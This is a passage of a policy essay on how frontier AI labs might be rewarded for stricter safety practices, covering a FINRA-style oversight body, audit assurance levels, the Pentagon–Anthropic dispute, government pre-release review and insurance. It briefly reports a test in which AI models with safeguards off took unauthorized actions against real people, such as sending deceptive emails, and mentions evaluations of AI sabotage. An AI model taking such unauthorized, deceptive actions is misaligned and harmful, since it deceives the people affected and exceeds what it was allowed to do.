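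Thomas suggests that Congress could replace the interim agreement with a law requiring every frontier lab to join a body that writes binding safety rules under a government agency's supervision. The body would work like FINRA, which sets rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and which they must join to trade securities. The Frontier Model Forum would take on this role for AI, and could suspend a model that a lab had released without the required tests. If the interim agreement had already run for a year, the body would start with tested rules.

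### Who could play the union's part?

Film producers signed because the union could send actors back to work. To get AI labs to sign, someone would need to control something they need as much as producers need actors, and provide it only to labs that sign.

**Staff** most obviously resemble a union. A lab would struggle to train a frontier model if its best researchers refused to work on it. Recruits already have some influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks people who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates may name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Signing a statement is much easier than striking, especially for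 people who own shares in the company. The threat of a strike is also getting weaker, since by June Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code.

Chip and cloud suppliers control the computing power that every lab needs. Nvidia could in principle give priority to labs that sign an agreement, but it earns more when all labs race. Google makes its own chips, so it would not depend on Nvidia. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop models, so cutting off a holdout would weaken a competitor and invite an antitrust case. Suppliers are more likely to help verify compliance than to enforce an agreement on their own.

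**Large customers** can require evaluators' reports before they buy. This works well for safeguards in products but badly for slowing development, because customers usually want better models sooner and can't see what a lab does with a model before release.

**Governments** come closest to the union's position, because they can hold up every lab's releases and let signers go first. The US government has shown that it can hold up releases. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, and that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. An agency could review models faster for labs that accept the interim terms, and could sponsor the agreement to reduce the antitrust risk of a joint slowdown. But a lab whose release is delayed can still use the model privately to build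 the next one. To control the pace of research, the government would need evaluators inside the holdouts too, and a holdout is unlikely to admit them unless a law requires it.

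## What do AI labs gain today by meeting a higher standard?

During the actors' strike, film producers could resume shooting if they accepted the union's terms, but frontier labs get no comparable reward today for accepting stricter safety terms. Anthropic has the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, yet in 2026 it lost the Pentagon as a customer because of limits it set, and the Commerce Department made it disable a new model. Most of the rewards a coalition might offer its members are still proposals, and holdouts can also get most of the rewards that already exist.

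### Audits, certificates and scorecards

A hospital choosing between two labs' models can't inspect either lab's safeguards, so it would need a certificate from someone who has inspected them. Nobody yet certifies a frontier lab as a whole, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes the audits that certification would require. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits and helps set standards for them but doesn't perform them.

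The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure how far outsiders can rely on an audit, not how safe the lab is. A lab that fails a deep audit has a higher level than one that passes a shallow audit, so a buyer would need to know both the level and the result.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Can a lab get it now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one AI system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
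| AAL-2 | More confidential information, and how the company as a whole handles risk | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading labs |
| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems and decisions, with less taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level, an auditor might examine a model's internals, training records and use of computing power, read the minutes of safety decisions, and interview staff. A lab could protect its secrets by letting only a few of the auditors see the most sensitive material, and only on site.

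Several labs already accept something like AAL-1. OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside evaluators such as METR early access to some models, and five companies have agreed to let the US government test their models. METR came closer to AAL-2 in 2025, when it read confidential material before publishing its own assessment of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, but that review covered only one kind of risk rather than the whole company. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that auditors usually get only the access that any paying software developer has.

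The six signers of the White House accord could satisfy it with an AAL-1 audit and truthfully tell customers that they had an independent auditor.

Allowing outsiders to test its models can also make a lab look worse. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI with some of their safeguards turned off. It counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as sending deceptive emails, and 17 of them came from Anthropic's model. A lab that had refused the test would have avoided the bad publicity.

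The closest thing to a certificate is ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Anthropic earned certification in January 2025, the largest cloud companies also have it, and Microsoft asks some of its suppliers for it. The auditor checks only that a company has a process for managing risk, the same weakness that the chemical industry's audits had. Standards specifically for frontier AI are being developed. ANSI (2026), which coordinates American standards, has invited contributors to one on risk management. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* backs a project called Appia that will write criteria for outside assessors.

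Scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's don't need a lab's consent, so a holdout can't escape a bad grade by declining to take part. Guidelight has also published its own standards and a first scorecard. But there is little sign that companies lose customers over a bad grade, and xAI got an F without any obvious commercial damage.

### A body that could stop a release

A holdout could not ignore a certificate it needed to release a model. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, describes how quickly this idea spread after he proposed it in April. In June, Google called for FARO, an industry-run body modeled on FINRA, the organization that brokerage firms have to join. In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body, funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government. Labs would take part voluntarily at first but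 would later have to meet its standards before releasing a model.

During the voluntary phase, members would mainly gain a say in rules that might later bind everyone. Thomas suggests adding a bigger, immediate reward by making compliance a condition of federal contracts. In the mandatory phase, a holdout could lose the whole American market, a far larger penalty than any customer or insurer could impose.

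The most common objection is that the big labs would write rules to suit themselves. Thomas would give independent members two or three more board seats than the industry, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Companies would elect the industry's representatives instead of getting a seat each. The government supervisor would decide which companies have to join, because incumbents could otherwise set the membership rules to their own advantage. Thomas would start with any developer that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which only a handful of models on the market reach.

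These safeguards do less for open-weight developers. Under Thomas's plan, companies that deploy open-weight models would be subject to the supervisor's rules without taking part in the body. An American company could run a foreign open-weight model only if the model was on a register of models that had passed safety tests, and the company would have to attest that it hadn't weakened the model's safeguards. A determined individual could still download the model, so the rule would mostly affect businesses.

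A supervisor could also use the body for political ends, since the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. To guard against this, Thomas proposes that only the board be able to remove its own members. He agrees that Congress could in theory create an ordinary regulator with the same powers, but doubts that it would let a federal agency pay engineers the $1 million a year that good ones cost.

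OpenAI's plan for federal legislation is weaker on this point. It would require a government evaluation before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the evaluator couldn't block the model. The developer could also release the model if the evaluator missed a deadline, so a holdout would only have to wait for the evaluation to end or the deadline to pass.

In July, the White House was reviewing a plan for a body that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Hassabis wanted a body running before the end of the year, but Congress has not created one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own around the new year, but it would have no government oversight, so it could not keep a holdout's model off the market.

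### How the Pentagon replaced Anthropic

The largest buyer to act on a lab's safety policy in 2026 punished the lab because the policy was too strict. That buyer, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block any use, so the limits existed only in the contract.

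That fall the department asked for the right to "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a "supply chain risk," a designation normally used against foreign adversaries, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

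Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with it, including business unrelated to defense. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began dropping Claude within days.

At that point Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards to supply models for the unclassified systems. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater."

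On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all signed the whole EU code and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. The four that took the work broke no promise, because neither arrangement has rules on military use. But if a coalition's members replace one another whenever a customer objects to a limit, that customer has no reason to accept the limit.

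Replacing Claude still took months. In September, officials expected to have all classified work moved off it by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and struck them down on August 27. She ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it in public. The evidence included a March 4 email in which a senior Pentagon official told Amodei "we are very close here," a day after Hegseth had formally declared the company a security risk.

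Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the ruling underrated the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A commander planning an operation does have reason to worry about this, but Judge Lin found that Anthropic couldn't access or change a model once the military had it.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so it wouldn't perform tasks the department considered authorized, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The ruling concerns only Anthropic, but a future defense secretary could have the same fear about any lab that trains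 its models to refuse some requests.

Together the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work, while Lin's order blocks both the ban at other agencies and the order against contractors' unrelated business. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors," Vincent (2026) reported in a later DefenseScoop article. The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant it.

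Even a complete victory would not bring the Pentagon back as a customer. Under Lin's order, the department may choose any AI supplier, so it can lawfully keep preferring labs with fewer limits.

Anthropic's best protection has been the quality of its models. In April, while the Pentagon was still trying to remove Claude, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding security flaws. Soon afterward, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it.

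### Did other customers move?

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. The order to contractors put much more revenue at risk, because many large companies do at least some military work. Anthropic feared that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," which is at least twenty times the agreement's maximum annual value.

Before the March injunction, more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. In September the company said the designation had already cost it billions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). These figures come from Anthropic, which had to show the courts that it was being harmed.

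Some consumers moved to Claude after the ban. That weekend, it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and the research firm Sensor Tower found that Americans deleted ChatGPT from their phones almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday. This is the clearest sign so far that a safety limit can win customers. But the shift followed a week of front-page news, and phone users can change apps in a minute.

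Businesses change suppliers less easily. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, only 11% of companies had switched AI suppliers in the previous year. Companies choosing a model cared most about its performance, so a holdout with the best model would probably keep most of its business customers.

### Buyers that ask for safety evidence

Some public buyers do ask AI suppliers for documents. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies that buy a language model to obtain a description of it and the supplier's rules for its use. This was meant to enforce Trump's order against "woke" AI, so a supplier can comply without showing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. In March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom told California officials to develop certifications for AI suppliers on matters such as illegal content, bias and civil rights.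 These rules may improve products, but they would not show buyers how Anthropic and xAI differ on the most serious risks.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defense. This rule would give auditors steady work, as California cities did for architects by ordering certified buildings. It would also be much easier to defend in court than California's ban on buying from carmakers that disputed its authority, because it would concern the product rather than the seller's politics.

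For now, a lab can't count on government buyers as a group to reward a higher standard. If a health ministry demands stricter safeguards and a defense ministry demands fewer, a lab may be able to serve both with different versions of a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. But if the defense ministry also penalizes suppliers for what they say in public, the lab has to weigh one customer against the other.

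### Government review before release

In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models before release. The order let them keep secret the tests for choosing those models and gave the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. On August 4, the White House presented the system to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it.

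The administration has not published the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports some of the terms, based on accounts from people familiar with it. A developer can give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. The framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said it defines neither term clearly. "Trusted partners" get early access to the models, and the public doesn't know who they are.

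A lab might join the coalition to avoid restrictions like the ones the government placed on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June and then on an OpenAI model. Officials lifted both sets of restrictions after informal talks. The two labs had ranked in the top three of the safety index the previous December (Fortune, 2025), but their records evidently didn't protect them.

This may be because the government was reacting to what the models could do. The labs that do the most safety work also build some of the most capable models, so a review based on capability will delay them more often than it delays a careless lab with a weaker model. Such a review rewards good conduct only if careful labs get through it faster, and nothing known about the framework suggests that they do.

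A faster review could save a lab a lot of money. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a lab sells $2 billion of AI services a month and loses a quarter of those sales to rivals while it waits. A 30-day review would cost it about $500 million. If a lab with a deep independent audit waited only ten days, it would save about $330 million per review, which would pay for a very thorough audit.

Smaller labs complain that the rules are private and were explained to only a handful of companies. Open-weight models seem to be outside the framework. Some people think this helps their developers, who face no delay and can use the time to catch up. Others fear that customers will prefer models the government has approved. Both could be true, since a start-up choosing a cheap model may not care about approval, while a bank probably would. The exemption also means the framework doesn't cover Alibaba,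 DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose models worry Washington the most.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington policy group, objected that a rulebook can't protect the public if only tech companies have read it. ARI (2026) also complained that the administration was regularly stopping releases "based on unspecified criteria." Secrecy also weakens the incentive, because a lab can't work toward a standard it hasn't seen. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

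### Insurance and liability

Nuclear operators pay less for insurance when their industry's inspectors give them good grades. AI labs have no similar arrangement, and many insurers would rather not cover AI. In late 2025, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from ordinary business liability cover.

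This kind of exclusion applies to careful and careless companies alike, so it gives neither a reason to improve. Brundage and colleagues want regulators to settle quickly whether insurers may use such exclusions, and want governments to buy only from frontier companies with insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer that had to pay for a lab's accidents would have a reason to inspect the lab, just as boiler insurers had a reason to inspect boilers.

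The insurance amounts are small so far. OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025, while Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. If a lab paid $30 million a year for its policy, a 20% discount for good safety would save it $6 million a year, or 1% of the $600 million that the lab in the earlier example spends annually on safeguards.

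Insurers are more active with companies that build products on top of the labs' models. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that has two co-authors on *Frontier AI Auditing*, has a standard for AI agents and arranges insurance for companies that meet it. If those companies needed evidence from the lab that made the underlying model, pressure from insurers could reach the lab, as pressure from fire insurers reached makers of electrical parts.

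Promising more can increase a lab's **liability**. A person harmed by a model can use the lab's published framework to argue that the lab broke its own rules. Following a recognized standard can help a lab show that it took reasonable care, but courts don't have to treat compliance as a full defense.

California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, tried to reverse this incentive. It would have let the state approve private organizations to certify AI developers. In its early form, the bill gave certified developers a defense against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Holdouts would have faced those lawsuits without this defense, so certification would have been worth more to companies with more dangerous models. The bill stalled in committee that year.

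Certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, and injured people would then lose their claims because of a worthless certificate. Under a narrower shield, courts could presume that a certified lab had been careful unless a victim proved otherwise. The state could also withdraw the protection if the lab had misled its auditor.

### Investors and recruits

Investors kept backing Anthropic through the Pentagon dispute, though some had contacted the company with worries about the designation. They valued it at $380 billion in February 2026, two weeks before the ban, and it was worth about $900 billion around the time of the May agreements, according to The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms*. But Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly enough to explain most of the increase, so the valuation doesn't show that investors were paying for safety.

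Holdouts raise money easily too. xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026, a month after the Future of Life Institute gave it a D for safety. Shareholders who want a safer company may also be unable to force it to change. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he can defeat any proposal from other shareholders.

The evidence on recruits is somewhat better. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. But Anthropic was also growing fast, and its shares were rising in value. The data can't separate the appeal of that growth from the appeal of its reputation for safety. Still, a few researchers can greatly affect a frontier model, so a lab that loses several of them to a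 more careful rival has a stronger reason to change than one that loses a few million dollars in sales, if the people leaving say why.
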